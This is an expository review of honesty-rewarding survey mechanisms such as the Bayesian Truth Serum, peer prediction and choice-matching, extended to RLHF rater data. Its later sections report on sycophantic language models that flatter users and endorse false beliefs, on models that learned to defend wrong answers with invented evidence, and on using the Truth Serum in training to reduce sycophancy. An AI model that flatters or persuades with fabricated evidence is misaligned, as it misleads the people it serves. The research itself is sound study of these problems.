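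Suppose 30 people in a group of 100 privately agree with an unpopular statement. Ten of them hide it, and the other 20 say that they agree. Another 14 people disagree but tick "agree" because they misread the question, so the survey records 34 in agreement. If a reward for honesty made everyone careful and truthful, agreement would fall to 30, and a researcher who expected it to rise would conclude that the reward had backfired.

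Carelessness could explain part of the drop that Neville and Williams found. They left out attention checks, the trick questions that catch people who aren't reading, to see whether BTS would reduce careless answers as well as dishonest ones. Someone who answers at random averages 3 per statement, or 30 in total, well above the fee-only group's 25, so a method that made such people read the statements would lower the average. But to account for the whole difference, more than a quarter of the fee-only group would have had to answer at random while nobody in the BTS groups did. Random answering would also have affected most of the statements, not just four.

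Schoenegger avoided the assumption by testing only for change, but a significant result then doesn't show that the answers improved. A bonus for finishing quickly would probably change people's answers too. In comments that appear in Ostojic's *Understanding the key ingredients of the Bayesian Truth Serum* (2022), Dienes had suggested a more demanding test for the replication. He wrote that BTS is useful if it moves the average towards the truthful answer, so the researchers could test for that. This is possible for a coin toss, but for torture they would need to know how many people sincerely think it permissible, which is what the survey was meant to find out.

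Before testing a method, researchers can at least check whether social pressure pushes people to agree or disagree with a statement. They could ask a separate group which answers would make a person look bad, or compare what people tell an interviewer with what they write anonymously. If people agree with the statement more often anonymously, the pressure is to disagree, and a method that makes people more honest should raise agreement. Neville and Williams recommend that future studies test such assumptions.

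Even this gives only the direction for the average person. A student who thinks that men have a harder time finding work may hide that view from her friends, while her uncle, who thinks the opposite, may hide his view from his own friends. If both started answering honestly, their answers would move in opposite directions and the average might not change.

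## Peer prediction for crowd workers and choice-matching in a Warsaw survey

Companies that need labels for thousands of photographs often pay people online a few cents per picture. These crowd workers earn the same whether they look carefully or click at random, and checking every label would mean redoing the work. A cheap alternative is to show each photograph to two workers and pay them if their labels match. In 2004 Luis von Ahn and Laura Dabbish turned this idea into a computer game, in which two randomly paired players saw the same picture and scored by typing the same word.

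Paying people for matching answers encourages them to guess what most others will say. In an example from *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, a worker recognises the animal in a photograph as an Iberian lynx but doubts that other workers will. She can expect to earn more by typing "lynx", so the company never learns which species it is. Faltings, Jurca and Radanovic (2017), in *Peer Truth Serum*, show that paying for agreement rewards honesty if each worker believes that her own answer is the most common one. That belief is reasonable for two people reading the temperature in the same room, but not for someone who knows that her opinion is unusual.

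### Paying for a forecast instead of a match

Peer prediction was an early attempt to solve this problem. In *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004) proposed that each worker report only her own rating. The organiser uses that rating to forecast another worker's rating, then pays the first worker according to how well the forecast does under a scoring rule.

Suppose Anna and Ben each test a kettle of the same model. Half of all models are good and satisfy 85 per cent of users, and the other half are poor and satisfy 45 per cent. Ben therefore has a 65 per cent chance of being satisfied before the test. If Anna is satisfied, Bayes's rule raises that chance to 71 per cent, and if she is disappointed, it falls to 54 per cent. The organiser uses these two figures as Anna's forecasts and scores them with the logarithmic rule.

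| Anna's report | Forecast that Ben is satisfied | Score if Ben says "satisfied" | Score if Ben says "disappointed" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Satisfied" | 71% | −0.34 | −1.24 |
| "Disappointed" | 54% | −0.62 | −0.77 |

Suppose Anna is dissatisfied with the kettle. She still thinks Ben is more likely to be satisfied than not, so paying her for agreeing with him would encourage her to lie. Under peer prediction, she expects a score of about −0.69 if she tells the truth and −0.75 if she lies. The difference is small, but the organiser can multiply all the scores to make honesty worth the effort, and add a fixed sum so that nobody loses money.

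Anna doesn't have to calculate anything, but the organiser has to know what share of models are good and how often good and poor ones satisfy people. Miller and colleagues suggest estimating these figures from past ratings. If the estimates are wrong, the method can reward lies. Suppose Anna and Ben know that 90 per cent of this brand's models are good, while the organiser still assumes half. After a disappointing test, Anna gives Ben a 73 per cent chance of being satisfied. That is much closer to the forecast attached to "satisfied" (71 per cent) than to the one attached to "disappointed" (54 per cent), so she can expect a higher reward if she lies and says she was satisfied.

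### Small groups and rare answers

The Bayesian Truth Serum doesn't require the organiser to have these figures, because respondents forecast one another's answers. But Prelec's proof requires a large group, and *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations* (Witkowski and Parkes, 2014) gives an example with three people in which a respondent does better by lying.

In their example, there is a 70 per cent chance that 80 per cent of people would say yes to a question, and a 30 per cent chance that only 10 per cent would. Someone whose true answer is yes should therefore expect a 76 per cent chance that another person says yes. Suppose Anna's true answer is yes, and Ben and Carla answer honestly. To score Anna against Ben, Prelec's formula for finite groups takes Carla's answer and adds an imaginary yes and an imaginary no, so that no share is zero. If Carla says yes, the formula counts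 two yeses out of three, or 67 per cent. Carla predicted 76 per cent, so the formula treats yes as rarer than predicted, even though the only real answer it counted was a yes. Overall, Anna expects a score of −0.45 if she tells the truth and +0.30 if she says no. In a very large group with the same beliefs, she would expect +0.19 for the truth and −0.24 for the lie.

Witkowski and Parkes's own method, the robust Bayesian Truth Serum, works for yes-or-no questions with any group of three or more:

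1. Ben forecasts the chance that another person will say yes.
2. If Anna says yes, the organiser raises Ben's forecast, and if she says no, lowers it by the same amount. The amount is the distance from Ben's forecast to 0 or 100 per cent, whichever is nearer.
3. A quadratic scoring rule compares the adjusted forecast with Carla's answer and pays Anna accordingly. Anna also earns a separate score for her own forecast.

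Suppose Ben's true answer is no, so he forecasts 34 per cent. Anna's "yes" would raise this to 68 per cent and her "no" would lower it to zero. If Carla says yes, Anna scores 0.90 for answering yes and zero for answering no. Averaged over everything Ben and Carla might say, Anna's expected score is 0.79 if she tells the truth and 0.66 if she lies. The quadratic rule gives a higher expected score to whichever forecast is closer to her real belief, and because her own answer is yes, she thinks Ben's forecast should be higher. Scores are never negative, but the method still requires everyone to start with the same beliefs.

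Faltings and colleagues went back to paying for matches, but paid more for matches on rare answers. Their Peer Truth Serum divides a fixed payment by the share of earlier workers who gave the same answer. Suppose 80 per cent of earlier workers typed "lynx" and 5 per cent typed "Iberian lynx". With a fixed payment of 1 cent, a match on "lynx" pays 1.25 cents and a match on "Iberian lynx" pays 20 cents. A worker who recognises the Iberian lynx might think that 10 per cent of the others will recognise it too and that 78 per cent will type "lynx". She expects 2 cents for the precise label and slightly under 1 cent for the vague one. Someone who knows only the earlier shares expects 1 cent from either label.

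Under this method, workers don't have to make forecasts or draw identical conclusions from what they see. But what a worker sees must raise her estimate for her own answer by a larger factor than her estimate for any other. The published shares must also be close to what workers believed beforehand. Otherwise workers may gain by giving an answer that the shares understate, regardless of what they saw. Faltings and colleagues prove that, if workers are better informed than the published shares, such lies still bring those shares closer to the truth. That may be enough for mapping air pollution, but not for learning what a particular person thinks.

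### Agreeing without looking

When workers' pay depends only on one another's answers, they may be able to earn more by agreeing on an answer in advance. If Anna and Ben both report "satisfied" without opening the box, each scores −0.34 every time, while honest testers average −0.63. Neither gains by switching to "disappointed", which would score −0.62. This is called an uninformative equilibrium, because the answers contain no information about the kettle. The Peer Truth Serum has the same weakness. If everyone typed "Iberian lynx" under every photograph, each match would pay 20 cents until the published shares reflected these answers.

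One remedy is to compare answers across many similar tasks, an approach that Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh introduced in 2013. In a simple version, two workers say whether each photograph contains a cat, and half of the photographs do. A worker earns 1 cent when her answer matches her partner's on the same photograph, and loses 1 cent when her answer on one photograph matches her partner's on a different one. Suppose careful workers agree on 80 per cent of shared photographs. Their answers on different photographs match about 50 per cent of the time, so they earn an average of about 0.3 cents. Two workers who always say "cat" earn nothing, because they gain 1 cent and lose 1 cent every time.

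Yuqing Kong and Grant Schoenebeck's *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* explains why this works using mutual information, a measure of how much one worker's answer reveals about another's. It is zero if the answers are unrelated or if one worker always gives the same answer. Suppose the organiser pays Anna an amount equal to the mutual information between her answers and Ben's. Ignoring what she saw, adding random errors or merging two categories cannot make her answers more informative about his, so honesty pays her at least as well, whatever Ben does.

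The same idea explains what went wrong with the kettles. Suppose the organiser subtracts from each score what an uninformed forecast of 65 per cent would have earned. Honest testers then average about 0.015, which equals the mutual information between their ratings. If both testers always say "satisfied", the mutual information is zero, but each still earns 0.09 because the organiser scores their reports as if they came from real tests. An organiser with answers to many questions can use them to estimate how informative the answers are, and stop paying for agreement that carries no information.

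This protection has limits. As with the Bayesian Truth Serum, workers who all swap "cat" and "no cat" earn as much as honest ones, and Kong and Schoenebeck prove that no truthful method can prevent this without prior knowledge. Workers might also agree to report something easier to see, such as whether the photograph was taken indoors. If half the photographs were taken indoors and the workers never disagreed about which, they would earn 0.5 cents per photograph, more than workers who looked carefully for cats. The method's proof doesn't rule this out, because it covers only distortions of what workers would have reported honestly, and whether a photograph was taken indoors is a separate observation. The method also doesn't help with a single question, such as whether it is wrong to eat meat, because it needs many similar questions to compare. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground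 truth* says one such method needs about 20 questions when each has ten possible answers.

### Whether workers respond

Workers do exploit these weaknesses when they can see them. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* describes a 2014 experiment by Alice Gao and colleagues, in which online workers played a peer prediction game many times. The researchers showed them how much each combination of reports would pay. The workers quickly settled on false reports that paid more than the truth, while a control group on fixed pay was more honest. The game was easy to exploit because it had two possible reports and many rounds in which to learn. Honesty also took no effort, so fixed pay didn't have its usual disadvantage.

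Results for the Peer Truth Serum are better, though modest. It improved the data slightly but significantly in trials with students grading one another's work and with online workers reporting on themselves. It is unclear how well participants in these trials understood the method. Faltings and colleagues report an experiment on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, in which earlier tasks biased workers' later answers. After ten tasks with an answer of 100, for example, workers tend to guess too high when the next answer is 50. Extra pay for uncommon answers eliminated the bias. The task had a correct answer that careful workers could find and expect others to find.

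Even payment for agreement can work if workers trust the people they have to agree with. Ezra Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 people to make forecasts and told some of them that they would earn the most by matching a team of proven forecasters. This group was more accurate than people on fixed pay and about as accurate as those whose pay depended on what happened. On a moral question, the same instruction would encourage people to copy the supposed experts.

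The review concludes that most of these methods are too complicated for researchers to explain, so participants cannot respond to the incentives. Bayesian markets, which Aurélien Baillon proposed in 2017, replace the formulas with a bet. Participants can buy or sell an asset whose value in dollars is the share of participants who buy it. Suppose people satisfied with their jobs think 67 per cent of others are too, and dissatisfied people think only 33 per cent are. If everyone expects satisfied people to buy and dissatisfied people to sell, then at a price of 50 cents satisfied people expect to gain by buying and dissatisfied people by selling. Each person's trade reveals their opinion. However, the method works only for yes-or-no questions, and the organiser has to set a price between the two groups' expectations.

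In one experiment, a Bayesian market had no effect on honesty. A similar method called peer betting did better. Baillon and two colleagues explained the payments in full, without saying that honesty was the best strategy, and asked people to guess which of two boxes was correct. People could do unpaid work to earn a marble drawn from that box as a clue. Those betting on their peers' answers did more of this work than people on fixed pay, but less than people betting on the box itself. In another study, peer betting increased admissions of breaking safety guidance on infectious disease by 10 per cent.

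### Choice-matching

In 2019 Jakša Cvitanić, Prelec and two colleagues published another method that is meant to be easy to explain. Choice-matching uses two questions. The main question asks for an opinion that nobody can check, and the auxiliary question has an answer that the organiser can reward. In the original version it works like this:

1. Each person answers the main question, for instance whether she would agree to wear a sandwich board.
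2. She predicts what share of people will give each answer.
3. A scoring rule rates everyone's predictions.
4. Her pay is a weighted average of her own prediction score and the average score of everyone who gave the same main answer.

Suppose Anna would wear the board and therefore expects 67 per cent of people to agree, while those who refuse expect 33 per cent. If she answers honestly, part of her pay depends on the scores of people who also predicted 67 per cent, which she considers the best prediction. If she says she would refuse, that part depends on the scores of people who predicted 33 per cent. Under the logarithmic rule, she expects those predictions to score −0.64 and −0.87. If both parts of her pay count equally, lying lowers her expected score by 0.12 points. She doesn't have to understand logarithms to see that she is better off grouped with people who think as she does.

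Like the Bayesian Truth Serum, choice-matching assumes that other people are honest and that those who give the same answer make similar predictions. People can still coordinate their answers. If everyone gave the same main answer and predicted that everyone would, all the predictions would be perfect.

Cvitanić and colleagues also described a more general version, in which the auxiliary question can be a real purchase. Suppose a researcher wants to know what people would pay for something that isn't for sale. The researcher can also ask what they would pay for a similar good that is for sale, and tell them that each person's offer may be replaced by the offer of someone who gave a similar answer to the hypothetical question. If people who value one good highly also tend to value the other highly, anyone who misstates their hypothetical value risks having their offer replaced by one from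 someone who values the goods differently. Since this version doesn't reward agreement, people have little to gain by coordinating.

### Solar panels in Warsaw

Zawojska and Krawczyk (2026), in *Choice-matching for incentive-compatible elicitation of stated preferences*, tried choice-matching with a public good. In early 2021 they surveyed Warsaw residents aged 40 or under, recruited from a university's panel of volunteers for economic experiments. After they dropped the few who finished fastest, 195 people remained, 100 in a baseline group and 95 in a choice-matching group.

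All respondents first decided how to split 1,000 zloty (about 220 euros) between themselves and a foundation that plants forests, which was the auxiliary question. The researchers would draw three people at random and carry out their decisions with real money. For the main question, respondents named the most they would pay in extra tax each year, for five years, for solar panels at places such as stations and parks. Earlier economists had warned against open-ended questions like this one. Nobody would have to pay the tax.

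The choice-matching group also learned that the researchers would draw three more people. Each person's forest donation would be the average of what people who placed a similar value on the solar panels had chosen to give. In one example from the instructions, someone who cares little about the environment names a large sum for the panels to make a good impression. The researchers would group him with keen environmentalists, and more of his 1,000 zloty might go to the forest than he wanted. A second example showed the risk of naming too little. The researchers formed seven groups after collecting the answers, so respondents couldn't aim for a particular group boundary.

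Average forest donations were similar, at 690 zloty in the baseline group and 668 in the choice-matching group, but the solar values differed. The similarity in forest donations was expected because both groups had read the same instructions up to that point.

| Solar panels, zloty per year | Baseline | Choice-matching |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 198 | 300 |
| Median | 100 | 120 |
| Middle half of answers | 20 to 200 | 60 to 400 |
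| People who said zero | 11 of 100 | 5 of 95 |

The difference between the groups was statistically significant, and it remained when Zawojska and Krawczyk left out the fastest and slowest fifth of respondents. In the choice-matching group, 58 per cent said they had definitely understood the instructions, compared with 81 per cent in the baseline group.

### Whether similar people gave similar amounts

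The method gives people a reason to be honest only if they expect others with similar solar values to have made similar forest donations. The actual link was weak. On a scale where 1 would mean that people ranked in exactly the same order on both amounts, the rank correlation was 0.15 across all respondents, 0.19 in the choice-matching group and 0.11 in the baseline group. Zawojska and Krawczyk take the higher figure as a sign that choice-matching made the solar answers more truthful, but in groups of this size a difference of 0.08 could easily be due to chance.

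Respondents' expectations matter more than the actual correlation. The researchers therefore asked 166 other people from the same panel to guess how the two answers were related, offering a chance of a prize for correct guesses. Only about half expected people who gave more to the forest to offer more for solar panels. More than a quarter expected them to offer less, and the rest expected no relationship. If respondents in the main survey thought the same way, about half of them had no reason to believe the explanation of why honesty would benefit them.

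The incentive was also small. Suppose the average forest donation was 640 zloty among people with the lowest solar values and 720 among those with the highest. Someone who moved from one group to the other would change the donation by 80 zloty, but only if she was one of the three people drawn from roughly 100. The average change would be about 2.5 zloty, or just over half a euro.

A weak correlation can even reward exaggeration. With the same averages, a woman who wanted the forest to get all 1,000 zloty would do best to name a high solar value, whatever the panels are worth to her, because that puts her in the most generous group. A man who wanted to give 300 would do best to name a low one. Honesty is best only for people whose preferred donation is close to their own group's average. Because the average donation was about two-thirds of the maximum, the people who wanted to give more than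 any group's average may well have outnumbered those who wanted to give less. If so, following the incentives would have raised the average solar value without making people more honest.

*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* describes another way to manipulate an earlier version of the study. A committed donor could name a low solar value and a high forest donation, which would raise the average donation of a stingy group, and then give away any money she received. This would lower solar values instead, but few respondents probably planned that far ahead.

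### Why the values rose

Zawojska and Krawczyk argue that open-ended questions can lead people to understate their values. Someone who expects the programme to cost her more than it is worth may say zero to discourage it, and someone who thinks her answer will set her tax may name a small sum. In an earlier survey by Christian Vossler and Scott Holladay, open-ended values also rose when the researchers explained how they would use the answers in a way that made honesty the best strategy. Hypothetical bias usually makes people overstate what they would pay, so a reward for honesty might be expected to lower the figures. Zawojska and Krawczyk reply that their experiment didn't compare hypothetical payments with real ones, because neither group would ever have to pay for the panels.

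The lower number of zeros fits this explanation but accounts for little of the rise. Without the zeros, the averages would be about 222 and 317 zloty, almost as far apart as before. The 75th percentile doubled from 200 to 400 zloty while the median rose by only 20, so much of the increase came from people who were already willing to pay a fair amount. They might have been understating their values to keep their tax down, but choice-matching would not have removed that motive. Its instructions explained how answers would affect a forest donation, not how a government might use them, and the incentive it added was worth a couple of zloty.

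The explanation may also have raised the values. Respondents had just offered an average of two-thirds of their money to a forest. Only the choice-matching group then read that people who give generously to forests probably value solar panels highly too. A respondent who had given 700 zloty might name a higher solar value to be consistent. Zawojska and Krawczyk rejected the idea that the longer text had made people more engaged, because both groups rated the solar programme as equally important. But people can spend longer on a question, or try to match an earlier answer, without thinking the programme matters more.

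The higher values therefore aren't good evidence of greater honesty, especially since nobody knew beforehand whether honest values would be higher or lower. A third group could read the same explanation but get no extra draws, which would separate the effect of the text from that of the incentive. Zawojska and Krawczyk suggest an experiment that assigns each participant a value for the good, so the researchers know which answer is true.

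## Preference data from language models and the people who rate them

Companies that build language models also buy judgements from crowd workers. In a common method called reinforcement learning from human feedback, a rater reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. The company uses many such picks to train a separate reward model to predict which answers raters will prefer. It then adjusts the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

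A rater chooses between answers, but her choice has very little effect on her. She earns the same fee whichever answer she picks, and she seldom has to act on the advice she approves. Her choice is therefore more like a response to a hypothetical survey question than a purchase.

### How firmly raters hold their preferences

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether raters would notice if someone changed their choices. Fifty people compared pairs of answers and explained each pick on a separate page. Four times per person, that page showed the answer they had rejected and called it their choice. They noticed 9 per cent of the 200 swaps. One rater had picked an answer that explained why people link Lucifer with the planet Venus. When shown the other answer, which said that Lucifer is a planet, the rater praised it as specific and accurate.

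This suggests that many raters didn't care much about their choices. It doesn't prove that the original picks were arbitrary, since a person can choose for a good reason and then forget which of two unfamiliar texts she chose. Some participants also didn't object to the swaps at the time but described them afterwards.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that some ratings express no preference. Political scientists call such answers non-attitudes. People give them to be cooperative, and may answer differently a few months later. Other raters form a preference on the spot, or have a firm one but understand "helpful" differently from other raters. When Ghafouri and colleagues dropped the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6 per cent of prompts. Dropping raters at random would also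 have changed some verdicts, but the inconsistent raters' answers leaned in one direction, so adding more such raters would not cancel the error.

### Agreeable and confident answers

Researchers call a model sycophantic if it agrees with users when it should correct them. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o excessively flattering, as *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts. A common explanation for sycophancy is that raters prefer responses that agree with the user.

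Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues checked this in three sets of human ratings in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026). Agreeing with a user who is right isn't necessarily sycophantic, so they also used a language model to judge whether each user's claim was valid. The table shows how often the preferred answer was more or less agreeable than the alternative. The last column gives the difference for mistaken claims about morals or relationships.

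| Data set | More agreeable | Less agreeable | Difference | Difference for mistaken moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (crowd workers) | 35.5% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena (users of an open site) | 28.4% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment (raters in five countries) | 15.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | −2.3 |

Overall, raters favoured agreement only modestly, and often where it was appropriate. The Chatbot Arena figure for mistaken moral claims is much more worrying, although people might dispute how a model classified those claims. The differences between data sets also suggest that the results depend on who the raters are and what the company asks them.

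Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) show in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that training can amplify even a modest bias. Suppose a model endorses a user's false belief 20 per cent of the time, and raters prefer the endorsement to a correction in 55 per cent of comparisons. In a standard model of such choices, the endorsement's reward then exceeds the correction's by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. Training multiplies the odds of endorsement by *e* raised to the power β × 0.2, where β measures how strongly the company optimises for reward. After training, the model endorses the false belief 23 per cent of the time if β is 1, 41 per cent if β is 5, and 65 per cent if β is 10.

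The same process reduces sycophancy when raters favour corrections. Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on questions where the user held a false belief, and found that the average reward was higher for agreement on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of them. They suspect that the bias is worse when people rate answers to their own questions, because a rater who holds the false belief will think the answer that agrees with it is correct.

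User studies suggest that people like mild agreement but not heavy flattery. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic answers about 9 per cent higher in quality and trusted the model more. But in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), ratings rose as answers went from critical to supportive, then fell as the answers became fawning. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) found that people trusted a deliberately objective assistant less than an ordinary one and were less satisfied with it.

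Raters also reward answers that sound convincing. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites an experiment in which models learned to defend wrong answers with invented or selective evidence. Human approval of the models' answers rose, while their accuracy hardly changed.

Rewarding honesty would do little about these problems, because a rater who likes being agreed with, or who finds a wrong answer convincing, is already reporting what she thinks. The problem is how the company uses honest answers, as it was with the Twitter users who sincerely wanted fewer attacks on their own side.

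### Raters who want to influence the model

Some raters may have a reason to misreport their preferences, because they care how the model will behave. Suppose five raters say how blunt a model should be, on a scale from 0 to 10, and the company uses the average. One rater wants 6 and expects the other four to average 4. If she says 6, the result is 4.4, but if she says 10, it is 5.2, which is closer to what she wants.

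*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that standard training methods can create such incentives, although most research assumes raters are truthful. In the example, the company could use the median instead. If the median is below 6, our rater can't raise it by exaggerating. But the median also ignores how far the other raters are from it, so the resulting model may suit them less well. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a similar trade-off between giving raters a reason to be honest and getting the best model. It also lists the Bayesian Truth Serum and peer prediction among the payment rules a company could use.

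These payment rules may not suit ordinary raters. A crowd worker who will never use the model has more reason to hurry than to manipulate it. Raters tend to choose the longer of two answers, and they can see which is longer without reading either. If they all chose this way, a method that pays for informative agreement would reward them. It would also reward workers who were asked to label photographs of cats but all reported whether each photograph was taken indoors. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) adds that shared working conditions can bias many raters in the same direction, so checking whether they agree won't reveal the bias.

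### Principles and scenarios

Researchers have also compared what language models say in general with what they choose in particular cases. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) asked three commercial models 23 general questions and followed each question with several concrete scenarios. GPT-4.1, for example, said that it was morally acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and that a self-driving car should swerve to hit one person instead of five. But it said that the car should not swerve if it would hit two people instead of five.

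Gu and colleagues worded each general question in ten ways and measured how often the model endorsed a principle, then how often its choices in the scenarios fitted that principle. A model that endorsed a principle every time but followed it in 60 per cent of scenarios would have a deviation of 0.4. The average deviation was 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. On moral dilemmas it was 0.24 for GPT-4.1 and 0.42 for Gemini, and on questions about returning favours it was 0.62 for GPT-4.1 and 0.29 for Gemini.

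Gu and colleagues also used a second measure, Kullback–Leibler divergence, which averaged 0.70 for GPT-4.1 and 0.42 for Gemini. They take this as a sign of deeper changes in GPT-4.1's internal reasoning. But they calculated both measures from the same answers, and the second gives more weight to shifts away from near-certainty. A change from 50 to 90 per cent scores 0.37, while an equal change from 99 to 59 per cent scores 1.22. GPT-4.1's higher average may simply mean that it gave more one-sided answers to the general questions.

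Some of the deviations aren't contradictions either. Someone can consistently accept one death to save five but not two, because the general question didn't ask about two. Another question asked whether people put looks before money when choosing a partner, but its scenarios told the model to choose as a particular person, who needn't do what most people do.

GPT-4.1 chose the better-looking, lower-paid partner when playing Peter and the better-paid, less attractive one when playing Kate, although Peter and Kate had the same looks and income. Its explanation for Kate's choice cited compatibility and did not mention gender. A model's stated reasons may therefore be no more reliable a guide to its choices than its stated principles.

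### Forcing a choice or allowing "it depends"

Gu and colleagues left the third model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, out of the comparison because it gave neutral answers to 84 per cent of the general questions, even though they had asked it to choose one of two options. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) studied how much neutral answers matter. They took 16 values, including truthfulness, privacy and creativity, and asked 24 models which value in each pair should take priority. They also gave the models 3,000 dilemmas in which each action favoured different values, and ranked the 16 values by how often the models chose actions that supported them. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rankings were identical.

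When the models had to choose one option every time, the correlation varied widely, and for Llama 3.1 405B it was about 0.2. Mahajan and colleagues then let the models answer the general questions with "equal" or "it depends", and left those answers out of the ranking. The correlation for Llama rose to about 0.7, although its choices in the dilemmas had not changed. When they allowed neutral answers to the dilemmas too, the correlation for many models fell to around zero or below.

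The first change probably removed noise. If a model has no settled priority between adaptability and creativity, a forced answer may depend on the wording, and there is no reason to expect it to match the model's choices in the dilemmas. The second change removed most of the evidence. If a model gives a definite answer to only 30 of 3,000 dilemmas, its ranking of 16 values depends on those 30 answers. So a low correlation could mean that the model doesn't follow its principles, that it has no firm ones, or that it sensibly declines to rank values without knowing the details.

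Mahajan and colleagues also told each model to follow its own stated ranking in the dilemmas. This did not reliably improve the match between the models' rankings and their choices, and it made the match worse for the Claude models.

Both studies call the models' choices in scenarios revealed preferences. In research on people, these would count as stated preferences, because the models only described what they would do in an imagined case and their answers had no consequences. The studies compare general answers with specific ones, much as psychologists might compare a student's view of utilitarianism with her answers to written trolley problems. Researchers who wanted an equivalent of the button in the mouse experiment would have to watch what a model does when it believes its actions have real effects.

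### Prices that do not add up

Some software now uses a language model to estimate what a person would pay for something, based on a description of that person's tastes. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested whether such estimates are consistent with one another. Like Samuelson's test of the shopper, their test checks for contradictions, not for whether the preferences are sensible.

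Suppose a language model estimates that a traveller would pay up to 300 dollars for a slow flight and 400 for a fast one. If the slow flight costs 220 dollars and the fast one 360, the traveller gains 80 dollars of value from the slow flight and 40 from the fast one, so the fast flight would have to be 40 dollars cheaper to be equally attractive. If the model is asked directly what price change would make the flights equally attractive, and it answers that the fast one could be 20 dollars more expensive, no single pair of values fits all its answers. The software would then recommend the slow flight if it used the estimated values and the fast flight if it used the direct answer.

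Ford and colleagues asked each of six models 300 such questions about flights, apartments and hotels, repeating each question 15 times. They divided the questions into nine groups and looked for the set of values that came closest to fitting the answers in each group. For five models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, no set of values fitted any of the nine groups, even allowing for random variation. For the sixth, Qwen 3.6 27B, this was true of four groups. The typical error was 2 to 6 per cent of the price for flights and apartments, but 19 to 45 per cent for hotels. In 2 to 12.5 per cent of the comparisons, depending on the model, the answers to the two kinds of question clearly favoured different offers.

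The test assumes that a person's gain from an offer is its value to her minus its price, which ignores budgets. A traveller with only 500 dollars might name 500 as her limit for either of two hotel rooms and still pay 100 dollars extra for the better one, which the test would count as inconsistent. Ford and colleagues also had no human answers for comparison. People contradict themselves too, so the models may be no less consistent than the people they stand in for.

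Even so, the results are a reason for caution about using models in place of survey respondents. Asking a model the same question a thousand times gives a precise average, but a different question about the same item may give a different and equally precise average. Economists can explain some of the differences between question formats by what respondents stand to gain or lose. That explanation doesn't work for a model, which will never have to pay for the hotel room or the tax. Ford and colleagues advise checking a model's figures against people's own judgements. Consistency wouldn't be enough, because a model could assign a consistent set of values that the traveller would reject.

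### A truth serum for sampled answers

Mytsyk and colleagues used the Bayesian Truth Serum to train models to be less sycophantic. They wrote 1,000 true-or-false questions, each with a user's opinion about the answer. For each question, they sampled 64 responses from one model and treated them as 64 respondents. Each response contained an answer and a forecast of the percentage of people who would say "true". They scored the forecast against the other responses, though, and did not check how well those responses matched what people would say. Training then made high-scoring responses more likely. The score didn't use the correct answers or any human ratings.

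In Mytsyk and colleagues' theory, each response either reports the model's own view or repeats the user's, just as some survey respondents give one particular answer whatever they think. Honest responses then score higher if the group is very large and the forecasts allow for the sycophantic responses, but they don't prove that training will make the model more honest.

Early in training, the forecasts may underestimate how often responses repeat the user's false claim. Suppose 40 of the 64 responses repeat it, while the average forecast is 50 per cent. The false answer then has an information score of ln(0.625/0.5), or +0.22, and the correct one has −0.29, so training favours sycophancy. Once the average forecast reaches 70 per cent, the scores become −0.11 and +0.22, and training favours the correct answer. Five training runs on the main model used some version of the score, and in four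 of them sycophancy rose before it fell.

The main experiment used SmolLM3, a small model with 3 billion parameters. On 100 test questions, the share of answers that changed when the user gave an opinion fell from 23 to 4 per cent. Accuracy when the user gave an opinion rose from 80 to 93 per cent. The table compares this result with those of other rewards, in percentage points.

| What training rewarded | Change in answers that flipped | Change in accuracy under pressure |
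|---|---|---|
| Full BTS score | −19 | +13 |
| Information score only | +24 | −29 |
| Prediction score only | −14 | +11 |
| Correct answers | −18 | +17 |
| Peer Truth Serum | −15 | +14 |
| Robust Bayesian Truth Serum | +11 | −13 |

The full score did about as well as rewarding correct answers, even though it doesn't use them. But the theory explains the results poorly. Rewarding the prediction score alone achieved most of the improvement, although that score doesn't depend on the answer a response gives. One possible reason, according to Mytsyk and colleagues, is that the model was told in its prompt that it would earn a reward for surprisingly common answers. The instructions might then have produced some of the effect, as they seem to have done in trials with people. The robust version, which has the stronger guarantee for small groups, made the model more sycophantic.

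The effect was also much weaker on other models. On the same test, sycophancy hardly changed in Llama, Qwen and Gemma models of similar size. It fell in Phi-3, but only after the researchers used the correct answers to choose a version of the model that hadn't started giving the same answer to everything. They ran each experiment once. Where correct answers are available, ordinary training on examples worked slightly better. After it, 1 per cent of answers still flipped, and it used about an eightieth of the computing.

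### What counts as a truthful sample

Prelec's assumption of a common prior fits 64 responses from one model to one prompt better than it fits answers from 64 people, because the responses all come from the same system. For the same reason, the responses are a poor substitute for the people's answers. If the model learned a popular myth in training, most of its responses will repeat the myth, and their agreement is not evidence that the myth is true. Mytsyk and colleagues acknowledge that their reward would preserve such an error.

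"Honest" also means something different here. A person who thinks it wrong to eat meat has that opinion before anyone asks, and lies if she denies it. In the theory of Mytsyk and colleagues, a model's belief is a set of probabilities, and each honest response is drawn at random according to them. If the model would answer "true" 70 per cent of the time without any pressure, "true" and "false" can both be honest responses. A person who answered like that would seem undecided.

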